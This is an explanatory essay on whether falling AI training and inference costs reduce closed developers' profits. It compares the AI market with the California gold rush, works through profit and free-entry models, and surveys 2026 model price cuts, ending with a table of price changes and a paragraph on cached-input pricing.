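# Do cheaper training and inference reduce the profits of closed AI developers? The gold-rush comparison and the evidence

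## Costs, prices and profit in the AI supply chain

Closed AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic build large models and sell access to them, but do not release the weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy. Other companies publish the weights of their models, which are called open-weight models, so that anyone can download and run them. Training is building a model, and inference is running it to answer requests. Both need compute, which means chips, data centres and power, or the amount of calculation they supply. Developers measure use in tokens, small units of text, and usually quote prices per million tokens.

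The falling cost of AI does not by itself show whether a closed developer's profit will rise or fall, because profit also depends on the price, the amount sold and fixed costs, and cheaper AI can change all of these. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability falls about 13-fold each year. Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from this figure. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok took it as a reason to think open-weight models a smaller threat than they appear, since the firms that make frontier models, the most capable ones available, also keep making any given level of performance cheaper. In TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), Skye Jacobs thought the trend could make it harder for developers to hold on to pricing power.

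### Who pays whom

The supply chain begins with makers of chip-making equipment, such as ASML in the Netherlands, which sell machines to chip manufacturers, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC makes chips for firms such as Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, and Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips. Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google buy chips, install them in data centres and rent computing time to model developers. Application makers pay the developers for tokens and sell users products built on the models, such as coding assistants. Each firm's revenue is therefore a cost to its customers. The developers form the model layer, between the suppliers of compute below and the makers and users of applications above.

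A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and servers make up 60% of its total cost of ownership. *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings, estimates that Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. By comparison, it spent $433 million in all of 2023.

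Treating each link in the chain as a separate firm is a simplification. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications, and OpenAI sells its own chatbot directly to the public. *Value Creation and Value Capture in AI* (Lorente, 2025) objects more generally to the "value chain" idea as a thin account of how value arises in AI, and proposes analysing data, model architecture and computing power as intertwined strands. The chain is still useful for tracing payments, but profit can move between links without leaving the company.

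### Hardware, algorithms, and the two costs they lower

An efficiency gain is any advance in hardware or methods that lowers the cost of a given capability. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate the two sources with a simple formula for training:

performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(investment))

Hardware price performance, *f*ₕ, determines how many computing operations a dollar buys. Algorithmic efficiency, *f*ₐ, determines how well a model trained with a given number of operations performs. The number of operations per dollar on graphics chips used for machine learning doubled roughly every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better image-recognition algorithms halved the operations required for a fixed accuracy about every nine months. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of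 labelled photographs, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

Whether an efficiency gain comes from hardware or algorithms affects who can keep it. Any developer that buys a more efficient chip benefits from it, though the chip's seller can capture part of the benefit by charging more. A laboratory that finds a better algorithm may be able to keep it secret, at least for a while.

Either kind of gain lets more actors afford a given capability, which Pilz and his co-authors call the access effect. It also lets each actor reach a higher capability with the same money, which they call the performance effect. A developer with a large budget can therefore stay ahead while its older capabilities spread to others.

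Training is mostly a fixed cost, which doesn't depend on how many customers a developer has, while inference adds a cost with each use. Cheaper inference widens the margin on each sale if the price stays the same. Cheaper training reduces what a newcomer must spend before selling anything, but it doesn't change the margin on each sale. A developer can also trade one cost against the other, for instance by training a small, cheap-to-run model for longer.

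It is hard to say how far cheaper training eases entry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about 5-fold a year, while algorithmic efficiency improves roughly 2- to 6-fold. Frontier developers have evidently put their savings into better models, and the fixed cost of the next frontier model need not fall. The gains may also be smaller for those who train at small scale. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that a decade of better methods could have improved efficiency only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ operations, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field. No commercial entrant trains at so small a scale (the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations), so this is better evidence that the gains depend on scale than of how large a newcomer's disadvantage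 would be. Direct estimates are also rough. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls by anywhere from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median near 10-fold, and the researchers consider the method quite unreliable.

### How fast the price of a given capability falls

The evidence on inference is better, because developers publish prices. Epoch AI's researchers tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. It fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). For example, in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for an average of $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna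 did so for $0.0004, a 725-fold drop.

Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level of performance, by 66% a quarter at the start and 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest this may be because a developer can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, part of the 13-fold figure reflects lower margins for developers, and only the rest reflects lower costs.

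In autumn 2026, OpenAI undercut its own flagship model within eleven weeks. GPT-6 Astra appeared in early September at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (Artificial Analysis, *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). By 17 November, the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, priced at $2 and $10, matched Astra on an index that combines many tests, at about 15% of the cost per task (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). An intermediate version had already come within a point of Astra in late September, at $0.72 per task compared with Astra's $3.26 (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days*, 2026).

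All of these numbers describe what customers pay. To estimate developers' savings, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compares price declines across all models with those among open-weight models. Many hosts can run the same open-weight model, so its price should be close to the cost of running it. On GPQA Diamond, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year across all models and 4.6-fold among open-weight models. On a mathematics test, the figures were 11.7-fold and 4.7-fold. The paper interprets the difference mainly as competition squeezing margins, but the error ranges are wide and overlap, so the share due to competition is uncertain. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, about 30% a year, it attributes roughly a 3-fold yearly gain to algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools that estimate with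 three from training and arrives at about 2.5-fold. Developers' unit costs for a fixed capability therefore probably fall several-fold a year, more slowly than Epoch AI's 13-fold.

Indexes that cover the whole range of models on sale also fall more slowly than Epoch AI's figures, which follow only the cheapest model at each performance level. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that the price per token, adjusted for quality, fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. His data do not establish that the price per completed task fell, though they rest on a single measurement of how many tokens each model uses. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives a fall of 71% a year. In both studies, the list price of a model already on the market hardly changes, but new models offer more for similar money and customers switch to them. A developer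 with an ageing model therefore loses sales volume before its price falls.

Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top performer on their benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. A company can therefore be paying less to provide an older level of capability while paying more to run its best model.

### The profit equation

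A developer's profit follows from four quantities:

profit = (price − unit cost) × quantity − fixed cost

Suppose a developer sells 1 billion units of AI output a year at $10 each. Inference costs $4 a unit, and training and other fixed costs total $5 billion. The developer earns $6 billion before fixed costs (its gross profit) and $1 billion after them. An efficiency gain then halves the inference cost to $2 a unit. The table shows possible outcomes if fixed costs stay the same, with totals in billions of dollars.

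| Outcome | Price | Units sold (billion) | Revenue | Gross profit | Gross margin | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | $10 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 60% | 1 |
| Price holds | $10 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 80% | 3 |
| Price falls by the full saving | $8 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 75% | 1 |
| Price halves, sales double | $5 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 60% | 1 |
| Price halves, sales do not grow | $5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 60% | −2 |

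The same technical advance can triple the developer's profit, leave it unchanged, or turn it into a loss. The result depends on how much of the saving competition forces the developer to pass on, and how much more customers buy at the lower price.

Competition is fiercest in commodities, such as wheat, which differ so little between sellers that buyers choose on price. Rivals undercut one another and push the price towards cost. This is especially dangerous for a business with high fixed costs. Once a model exists, any sale above $2 helps recover the fixed cost, so a seller short of customers has reason to keep cutting its price. If the price fell to $2, the developer in the example would lose its entire $5 billion.

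The opposite condition is rent, which is income above what was needed to bring a product or resource to market. It usually comes from scarcity. If investors would have funded the developer for a profit of $1 billion, the extra $2 billion it earns when the price doesn't fall is rent. That rent lasts only while customers have no equally good alternative. Chip sellers can also earn rent when demand exceeds supply, as Epoch AI reports is the case for AI chips.

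How much more customers buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. At an elasticity of 1, halving the price doubles sales and leaves total spending unchanged. Above 1, lower prices raise total spending. At an elasticity of 1.5, halving the price multiplies sales by about 2.8, and the developer in the example makes roughly $3.5 billion. At an elasticity of 0.5, sales grow by about 40% and the developer loses about $0.8 billion. A single firm that cuts its price can also take customers from rivals, so its sales may respond far more strongly than the market's. If every firm cuts prices at once, none gains this advantage, and their sales grow only as the market grows.

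Cheaper training lowers the fixed cost, and here too the direct benefit can reverse. In the starting example, halving the fixed cost to $2.5 billion raises profit from $1 billion to $3.5 billion if no new competitor enters. But a newcomer that could win half the customers at the going price would earn a gross profit of $3 billion, which is too little to cover the original $5 billion cost of entry but enough to cover $2.5 billion. If it enters, each firm makes a profit of $0.5 billion, half of what the incumbent made before training became cheaper, even without a price war.

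### Measures of value capture

Value capture is the part of a technology's value that a firm keeps as profit, as opposed to what suppliers, rivals or users receive. Writers on AI measure it by revenue, gross margin or operating profit. Revenue is everything customers pay. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving those customers, mostly inference. Operating profit also subtracts research, training, staff and sales, and corresponds to the last column of the table. When the price falls by the full saving, revenue drops by a fifth, gross margin rises from 60% to 75% and operating profit does not change. Depending on the measure, a writer could cite this result as evidence that the developer is doing worse, better or the same.

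Revenue is the easiest of these figures to find but the weakest guide to profit. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI brought in roughly $14 million and $6.5 million per employee, more than any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000. But the main expense for both firms is compute, so revenue per employee gives little indication of their profit.

Market value is what investors would pay for the whole company, and it reflects the profit they expect in future years. A developer that loses money every quarter can still gain value if investors believe its spending will give it a lasting lead. Investors may also value a chip maker less despite record profits if they expect the chip shortage to end.

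Gross margin also depends on how a developer classifies its expenses. A developer that counts inference for free users as a marketing expense will report a higher gross margin than one that counts it as a cost of sales, even if their operating profits are identical.

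## Who made money in the California gold rush

Writers on AI often borrow a saying about the California gold rush, that the miners stayed poor while the people who sold them shovels got rich. This is roughly right for miners who arrived after about 1849, though many who came in 1848 did very well. Some merchants did get rich for a few years, but many others went bankrupt.

### Cheap entry and falling earnings

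James Marshall found gold on 24 January 1848 while building a sawmill on the American River. Nine days later, Mexico signed a treaty ceding California to the United States. Soon afterwards, the American military governor, Colonel Richard Mason, abolished Mexican mining law without replacing it. The miners were legally trespassing on federal land until 1866, but nobody evicted them (Umbeck 1977, *The California Gold Rush*). Mason could hardly have removed them, because his soldiers earned $7 a month and kept deserting to the mines.

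The early miners worked placer deposits, where rivers had washed loose gold down from the mountains and left it in sand and gravel. They scraped it out of cracks in the rock with knives, or swirled gravel and water in a tin pan until the lighter dirt washed away. The tools were cheap, but the journey cost more. In Rawls and Orsi's essay collection *A Golden State* (1999), Daniel Cornford puts the overland trip at about $300, as much as many eastern farmers and workers earned in a year.

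About 6,000 miners took out some $10 million of gold in 1848. By 1851 yearly output had passed $80 million, but there were 100,000 miners, so the average miner's yearly find fell by about half, from about $1,700 to a little over $800. Cornford cites the historian Rodman Paul's estimates of a miner's daily earnings, which fell from $20 in 1848 to $10 in 1850, $5 by 1853 and $3 in the late 1850s. A skilled artisan in the East earned about $1.50 a day in 1848. The first miners therefore earned a lot, even though a five-cent loaf of bread cost 50 to 75 cents in California.

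Mining was open to everyone only briefly. Native Americans made up perhaps half of the miners in the summer of 1848, but white newcomers soon drove most of them out with extreme violence. In 1850 the state legislature began charging foreign miners $20 a month, and about 10,000 Mexican miners left. Merchants who were losing customers protested, and the legislature repealed the tax in 1851 but introduced a lower one in 1852.

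### How free entry uses up a rent

Umbeck adapts a model by the economist Steven Cheung to show why miners on open land tend to earn no more than an ordinary wage. Suppose *n* miners work a stretch of river. Each finds an average of 10 − *n*/10 dollars of gold a day and could earn $6 a day elsewhere. The table compares single ownership, where the owner can limit the number of miners, with free entry.

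| | Miners | Gold per miner | Total gold | What the miners could earn elsewhere | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single owner | 20 | $8 | $160 | $120 | $40 |
| Free entry | 40 | $6 | $240 | $240 | $0 |

The owner stops hiring at 20 miners, because the next one would add only $5.90 a day to the total and cost $6 in wages. Without an owner, that miner still joins, because he can expect to find $7.90, about $2 of which the miners already there would otherwise have found. Others follow until the average find drops to the $6 wage. The 20 extra miners raise output by $80 a day but give up $120 in wages elsewhere, and the $40 difference equals the profit the owner would have kept.

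Richer ground raises the average find, but this draws in more miners until the average falls back to $6. In the model, a better tool that everyone can buy has the same effect.

Miners also wasted effort by crowding onto the same ground. When someone struck a rich spot in 1848, others spied on him and hurried over, and observers saw four or five men digging inside a circle six feet across.

Miners might have been able to prevent this by agreeing on claims. From 1849 they held meetings that gave each man a plot of limited size. Umbeck, who collected nearly 200 of these agreements, believes they had created full private property by 1850. He points out that miners sold rich claims for thousands of dollars and spent heavily on ditches that would not pay off for months or years.

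Clay and Wright (2012), in *Gold Rush Legacy*, read the agreements differently. Of 52 codes from 1850 to 1852, all limited the size of a claim and 42 required the holder to work it. A miner who did not work his claim enough could lose it to a "claim jumper", often legally, and jumping was the most common way to acquire a claim. Their earlier paper, *Order Without Law*, argues that this balance between holders and jumpers led to chronic insecurity and litigation. McDowell (2012), in *Gold Rushes Are All the Same*, describes the claims of 1848 and 1849 as barely more than rights of use.

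The price of a good claim shows that some rent survived, but the rules mostly divided the land among whoever turned up. On one river bar that Umbeck describes, newcomers without claims outnumbered the holders, called a meeting and voted to cut every claim to forty feet. Such rules could keep the peace without keeping average earnings up. Earnings fell partly because of crowding and partly because the richest and shallowest gravel was running out.

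### Miners and everyone else

The most direct comparison of earnings is *Migrating to Riches* (Clay and Jones, 2008), which uses the censuses of 1850 and 1852 to study who went to California and how they fared. It found that gains were generally small or zero for miners and large for non-miners. This is good evidence against mining as a way to get rich, but weaker evidence for selling supplies to miners, because the non-miners also included carpenters, clerks and lawyers. The censuses also missed people who had already gone home, with or without gold. Clay and Wright note that total arrivals may have been as much as 50% larger than the population recorded in 1852.

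Ordinary wage earners did very well for a time, even if they never looked for gold, because employers had to compete with the gold fields for workers. Margo (2000), in *Wages in California during the Gold Rush*, used 5,753 records of what the army paid civilians at its Californian forts between 1847 and 1860. After adjusting for prices, he found that labourers' wages rose about sevenfold between the winter of 1847–48 and 1849. Artisans' wages rose about 3.6-fold, and clerks' nearly threefold, between the spring of 1848 and 1849. His price index leaves out housing, so the true gains may have been smaller. Real wages dropped sharply in 1852 as migrants kept arriving, but in 1860 they were still far above their level before the rush.

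In the 1860 census of two mining towns, Grass Valley and Nevada City, only one miner in ten reported owning any real estate or personal property, while half of the businessmen reported more than $1,000, according to research by Ralph Mann that Cornford describes. These figures, too, cover only people who were still in town, and a storekeeper who had failed in 1855 would probably have left or taken up other work. The gap between miners and surviving businessmen is therefore larger than the gap between miners and everyone who ever opened a shop.

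The historian Oscar Lewis estimated that fewer than one gold seeker in twenty went home richer. Writers often repeat the figure, but it is only an estimate, so the census and wage evidence is a better basis for the claim that most miners gained little.

### The merchants' record

Samuel Brannan is the usual example of someone who got rich by selling supplies. He published a San Francisco newspaper and had a store at Sutter's Fort, near the first diggings. San Francisco's papers had reported the discovery in March 1848 to little effect. In May, Brannan walked through the city waving a bottle of gold dust and shouting that it came from the American River. Umbeck suggests that he announced gold on land he couldn't fence off because the crowd would be good for his store.

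Brannan had also been collecting a 30% tithe on the gold found by his fellow Mormons, whom he led, and he used it to help stock the store. It is doubtful that he first bought up the pans in San Francisco for 20 cents each and then sold them for $15, as a popular story says. Umbeck's narrative includes the store and the tithe but doesn't mention him buying up pans. It is much safer to say that Brannan was early and had few rivals. Traders were so scarce in 1848 that some reportedly cheated Native Americans by weighing their gold against a specially heavy "digger ounce".

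Four Sacramento merchants became far richer than Brannan. Collis Huntington and Mark Hopkins sold hardware, Leland Stanford sold groceries and Charles Crocker sold dry goods before they helped found the Central Pacific Railroad in 1861. Trade with miners gave them money and standing, but their great fortunes came from the railroad, which the federal government supported with land grants and bonds.

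Other famous names fit the saying less well than their reputations suggest. James Rawls's introduction to *A Golden State* lists Levi Strauss, John Studebaker and Philip Armour among the entrepreneurs who prospered by "mining the miners". Strauss opened his San Francisco dry-goods business in 1853, after gold production had peaked, and he and the tailor Jacob Davis did not patent riveted work trousers until 1873. Studebaker made wheelbarrows for miners and Armour dug ditches, but both made their large fortunes later in the Midwest, Studebaker from wagons and Armour from meat.

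Trading was risky for ordinary merchants. A sailing ship from New York took five months or more to reach San Francisco around Cape Horn, so a merchant had to guess what would be scarce when it arrived. Eastern firms sent whole cargoes on speculation. When several ships arrived together, storage ran short and sellers had to take whatever price they could get. Wholesale prices in Margo's index rose in the first years of the rush and then fell abruptly, with one sudden drop in 1851 that reversed within a year.

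Bankruptcies rose after gold output peaked. PCGS's *The History of United States Coinage As Illustrated by the Garrett Collection* counts 77 in 1854 and 197 in 1855, with liabilities of more than $8 million in 1855. On 23 February 1855, a run on San Francisco's banks closed several of the best known, including Page, Bacon & Co. and Adams & Co. These figures don't give a failure rate without a count of the firms that survived, but they make it hard to believe that selling to miners was a safe way to profit from the rush.

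### From the pan to the water cannon

Miners soon adopted tools that could wash more gravel than a pan could. The rocker, or cradle, which reached California in 1848, was a wooden box on curved runners. One man shovelled in dirt while another poured water and rocked the box, and strips of wood on the floor caught the gold. Two men could wash about 300 pans' worth a day, roughly three times what they could with pans alone. In the winter of 1849–50 miners introduced the long tom, a larger version that needed three to six men and a continuous stream of water. The sluice, a long open trough, processed even more, and miners added mercury to trap the finest gold particles.

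Hydraulic mining began in March 1853, when Edward Matteson fixed a brass nozzle to a rawhide hose, fed it water from a barrel thirty feet above, and used the jet to undercut a bank of gravel. By the 1870s companies were using iron water cannons that could tear away a hillside in an afternoon.

These methods lowered the cost of handling each ton of gravel, which made poorer ground worth working. Total output still fell from $81 million in 1852 to about $47 million in 1859 as the rich deposits ran out.

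River diversions and canals required far more money than panning. In 1853 several companies spent $3 million diverting 25 miles of the Yuba River so that they could dig in its bed. By 1857 builders had spent about $12 million on 4,405 miles of canals, ditches and flumes. Miners at first pooled their labour and savings in small partnerships, and local merchants often bought shares when the miners' money ran short. As projects grew, companies raised capital from outsiders and hired miners for wages. By the late 1850s a substantial majority of miners probably worked for someone else.

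The investors did not necessarily do better than the miners. Maureen Jung, in another essay in Rawls and Orsi's collection, counts 2 mining and water corporations founded in California in 1850 and 53 in 1852. Many of them went into quartz mining, which meant digging up gold-bearing rock and crushing it. The crushing machinery wore out or did not work, and much of the gold went to lawsuits over claims. British investors put nearly $10 million into Californian mining shares, but few of these early corporations paid any dividend, and outside investment collapsed in 1853. High capital costs kept lone miners out of quartz mining but did not make it profitable for the companies that could afford it.

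### When suppliers earned more than miners

Suppliers did best when many customers arrived before rival sellers did. Anyone could start mining, which wore down miners' earnings but helped storekeepers, because every newcomer needed food and tools. A storekeeper who sold for cash kept the money whether or not the customer found gold, and no single miner bought enough to bargain over the price.

California's distance from other markets kept both goods and labour scarce at first. Margo estimates that during 1848, a 1% rise in Californian wages relative to the rest of the country increased the state's share of the nation's young men by only about 0.24%. By the early 1850s, the same rise increased it by between 1.7% and 2.6%. These estimates are for workers, but traders and their cargoes had to cover the same distances. Once they arrived, storekeepers faced open competition, much as miners on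 open land did. Anyone who could fill a ship could compete with them, and new sellers kept coming until the extra profit was gone, or until there were so many that everyone was selling at a loss.

A supplier also needed customers who could not act together against him. Jung describes how suppliers fared without this protection on the Comstock Lode, the gold and silver deposit that California prospectors helped open up in Nevada in 1859. Independent mills there crushed and processed ore for the mines. In the 1860s the San Francisco banker William Ralston and his agent William Sharon lent these mills money and then withheld ore from them. The mills could not repay their loans, and the two men took over most of the area's mills.

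## The argument that cheaper AI turns models into a commodity

Because anyone could start mining, the earnings of gold miners in California fell towards an ordinary wage, and some economists expect much the same for closed AI developers. Cheaper training lets more firms build a model of a given capability, and customers can switch between those models by changing a setting. Competition then pushes the price down towards the cost of inference, which is also falling. Each developer still has to pay for its next model out of a shrinking margin.

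Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo make this case in full in *Three theses on AI value capture* (May 2026). They argue that the leading AI companies are spending on a single, mistaken bet that whoever has the most capable model will capture the value it creates. In their view, model developers are stuck between customers who can leave immediately and suppliers who each dominate their own layer of the supply chain.

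### Cheaper entry

Doubts about whether AI developers can protect their profits go back at least to April 2023, when a Google engineer wrote an internal memo called "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". Investors use "moat" to mean a lasting advantage that protects a firm's profits from rivals. Meta had begun releasing the weights of its Llama models two months earlier, and in the memo, which soon leaked, the engineer warned that outsiders were improving open models quickly and for very little money. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) describes the memo's title as the critics' main argument against the valuations of AI companies.

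The best-known example since then is R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, notes that R1 matched OpenAI's o1 at reasoning for a reported training cost of under $6 million. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had projected in April 2024 that training a frontier model would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. Grogan takes the roughly thousandfold gap as proof that high training costs never protected the leaders. DeepSeek's methods were also public. R1's base model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it with 8-bit numbers, which need less memory and computation than longer ones. Grogan adds that most training data comes from the public internet, so it doesn't give any developer much of an advantage.

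This comparison makes entry look cheaper than it is. The $6 million covers a training run, but not the earlier experiments, salaries or chip purchases. R1 also matched a model that OpenAI had already released, while Amodei was talking about models that nobody had built yet. R1 is good evidence that a follower can match existing models cheaply, but not that anyone can surpass them cheaply.

Grogan also argues that each extra dollar spent on training improves models less. By his figures, GPT-3 cost $4 million to $5 million to train, GPT-4 cost $60 million to $100 million and GPT-4.5 cost about $500 million, while the gains on benchmarks shrank. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, GPT-4 raised the score from about 70% to 86.4%. But scores cannot exceed 100%, and that rise means GPT-4 made fewer than half as many mistakes. GPT-5 is better evidence for his argument. He reports that OpenAI used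 less computing power for GPT-5's initial training than for GPT-4.5's, and got better results by spending more on the refinement that follows. If that keeps working, having the largest training budget will matter less than it used to.

### Switching by changing a setting

Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that nothing ties a company to a language model the way network effects tied people to Facebook, where users stayed because their friends were there too. The company's software sends tokens to the model and receives tokens back, so the company can switch providers by changing a configuration file. The company also keeps the data it uses to adapt a model to its own work.

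Programmers report much the same. Woolf (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that new models are hard to tell apart except by feel, and that coding tools let him try another one with a toggle. Companies from Silicon Valley to Europe have turned to Moonshot and DeepSeek as their AI bills rose, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026).

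The argument applies best to companies that buy tokens for their own software. People who subscribe to a chatbot can cancel easily, but they don't choose by comparing token prices. The argument therefore applies less to OpenAI than to Anthropic. In *OpenAI 的大模型价格战，历史早已写过结局*, a 2026 article on OpenAI's price war, the Chinese commentator 研外之意 writes that OpenAI gets over 60% of its revenue from consumer subscriptions, while Anthropic gets about 85% from businesses.

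Garicano and Saa-Requejo suggest that an AI developer could still pull ahead of its rivals by learning from use. Google beat Microsoft in search this way, without network effects, because more searches gave it better results, which attracted more searches. They doubt that AI developers can do the same, because the most useful data sits on customers' servers and business contracts usually bar developers from training on it. Google's lead over Microsoft in searches by 2008 was also much larger than the lead they see the top developers holding over open-weight models. They accept that learning from use may work in some fields, such as coding, but this is an awkward exception because coding is where businesses have adopted AI most eagerly.

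Easy switching also does little for buyers who can't compare the models. Sarantinos (2026), in *The Graded Kilobyte*, argues that AI output is largely a "credence good", meaning that buyers often cannot judge its quality even after they receive it. A company may not notice that code is subtly wrong, so to be safe it sends even simple requests to the most expensive model. Sarantinos proposes a standard unit of output and independent graders who would test models continuously, and he expects a true commodity market to follow. If he is right, part of what leading developers now charge depends on customers being unable to judge quality, and better testing would reduce that part.

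### Open-weight prices as a ceiling

Garicano and Saa-Requejo think open-weight models would hold prices down even if the leading developers tacitly agreed to raise them, because customers could switch to a slightly less capable model. In their example, MiniMax M2.5, which they call the most used Chinese model, costs $1.15 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.6.

A ceiling that lets one seller charge 22 times as much as another needs some explanation. The two models differ in quality, so a well-informed customer will buy the closed one as long as

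closed price ≤ open price + extra value of the closed model

Suppose Opus and MiniMax need the same number of tokens for a job. If a million output tokens from Opus are worth $30 more to a company than a million from MiniMax, which cost $1.15, the company will pay up to $31.15 for them. If they are worth only $10 more, it will switch to MiniMax when Opus costs more than $11.15. A customer who knows both models and still pays $25 for Opus must value it at least $23.85 more than MiniMax.

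At these prices, cheaper inference for open-weight models hardly reduces the most that closed developers can charge any further. If MiniMax gave its tokens away, Anthropic's maximum price would fall by $1.15. Closed developers face a greater threat from better open-weight models, which cheaper training makes possible, and from closed rivals whose models are nearly as good.

By September 2026, some closed models were cheaper than the open-weight ones. A price comparison in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) lists OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Among the open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cost $0.15 and $0.60 off-peak and twice that at peak hours, and MiniMax-M3 cost $0.30 and $1.20. Among larger models, the open-weight ones were still cheaper. A million output tokens cost $4.40 from GLM-5.3 and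 $10 from GPT-6 Sol.

The price ceiling can also rise. In May the Miami Herald reported that DeepSeek would make a 75% price cut on its V4-Pro model permanent, and Martindale (2026), in *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*, gave the price in early August as $0.435 for input and $0.87 for output. By late September, according to Franzen, V4-Pro cost $0.66 for input and $1.98 for output at quiet times, and double that at peak hours. Even at quiet times, the output price had more than doubled in under two months. DeepSeek may have been selling below cost before, or it may have run short of chips, which would also explain why it started charging more at busy times.

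Companies that don't need to make money on models can push prices down too. The investment researchers at PitchBook think Meta, which earns its money from advertising, sells its Muse Spark models near or below cost to commoditise the market (*Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, 2026). A discounted version of Muse Spark was the cheapest model in Franzen's comparison.

### The cost of staying in the race

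A developer could survive on thin margins if it only had to train one model, but it has to keep training new ones. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an estimate by Epoch AI that the cost of training a frontier model has risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, which amounts to almost 14-fold in three years. If competition also halves the gross profit on each token every year, a developer has to sell 4.8 times as many tokens as the year before to cover the rising cost of training. A developer that stops investing keeps its cash for a while, but its rivals catch up and it can no longer charge a premium for its model.

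Garicano and Saa-Requejo's historical example is the British company EMI, which invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Godfrey Hounsfield, EMI's chief engineer on the project, shared a Nobel Prize for it in 1979. By 1980 EMI needed a rescue, which they attribute to the company spending everything it earned from the scanner on staying ahead. But EMI also competed with General Electric, which already sold and serviced X-ray machines in hospitals, so part of EMI's trouble was that it lacked a comparable sales and service network. An AI developer with strong ties to its customers would be in a better position than EMI was.

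Nicolas agrees with the critics that any single model soon loses its value, but he thinks they are wrong about the companies, because what matters is who stays ahead. Garicano and Saa-Requejo could accept this and still ask what staying ahead costs. They mention that Anthropic had just forecast its first quarterly operating profit, and they do not claim that AI developers can never be profitable. They argue that competition forces developers to spend such profits on the next model. That spending would hurt investors only if each new lead earned back less than it cost.

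### The price cuts of June to October 2026

The argument's best evidence is a run of price cuts in the second half of 2026. OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June and cut the price of the smallest, Luna, by 80% about three weeks after they went on sale. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) says such cuts often come months after a launch and names cheap Chinese open-weight models as one source of pressure. Martindale calculates that after the cut, Luna matched GPT-5.4, OpenAI's flagship in March, at about a thirteenth of its token price.

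The table gives old and new prices in dollars per million tokens. Most of the dates and prices come from Woolf's timeline, and the last row comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets GPT-6.1 Terra API Input Price at $1 Per Million Tokens* (2026). When a new model replaced an older one, the old price is the older model's.

| Date (2026) | Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 → 0.20 | 0.10 → 0.02 | 6 → 1.20 |
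| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 → 4 | 0.50 → 0.40 | 30 → 20 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 (new) | 10 → 10 | 1.00 → 0.25 | 50 → 50 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna (new) | 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.02 → 0.01 | 1.20 → 0.50 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol (new) | 4 → 2 | 0.40 → 0.20 | 20 → 10 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 (new) | 5 → 4 | 0.50 → 0.20 | 25 → 20 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol (new) | 2 → 2 | 0.20 → 0.10 | 10 → 10 |
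| Late October | GPT-6.1 Terra (new) | 2 → 1 | 0.20 → 0.05 | 12 → 5 |

Cached input is text that the model has already processed. An AI agent works through a task in many steps and resends the whole conversation with each one. The developer stores the earlier calculations and charges much less to reuse them. Because agents resend so much text, a cut in the price of cached input can greatly reduce the cost of running them. Woolf puts these "cache reads" at 96% to 99% of token spending by coding agents, and concludes that the 75% cut in Fable 5.1's cached-input price made it 70% to 75% cheaper to use.

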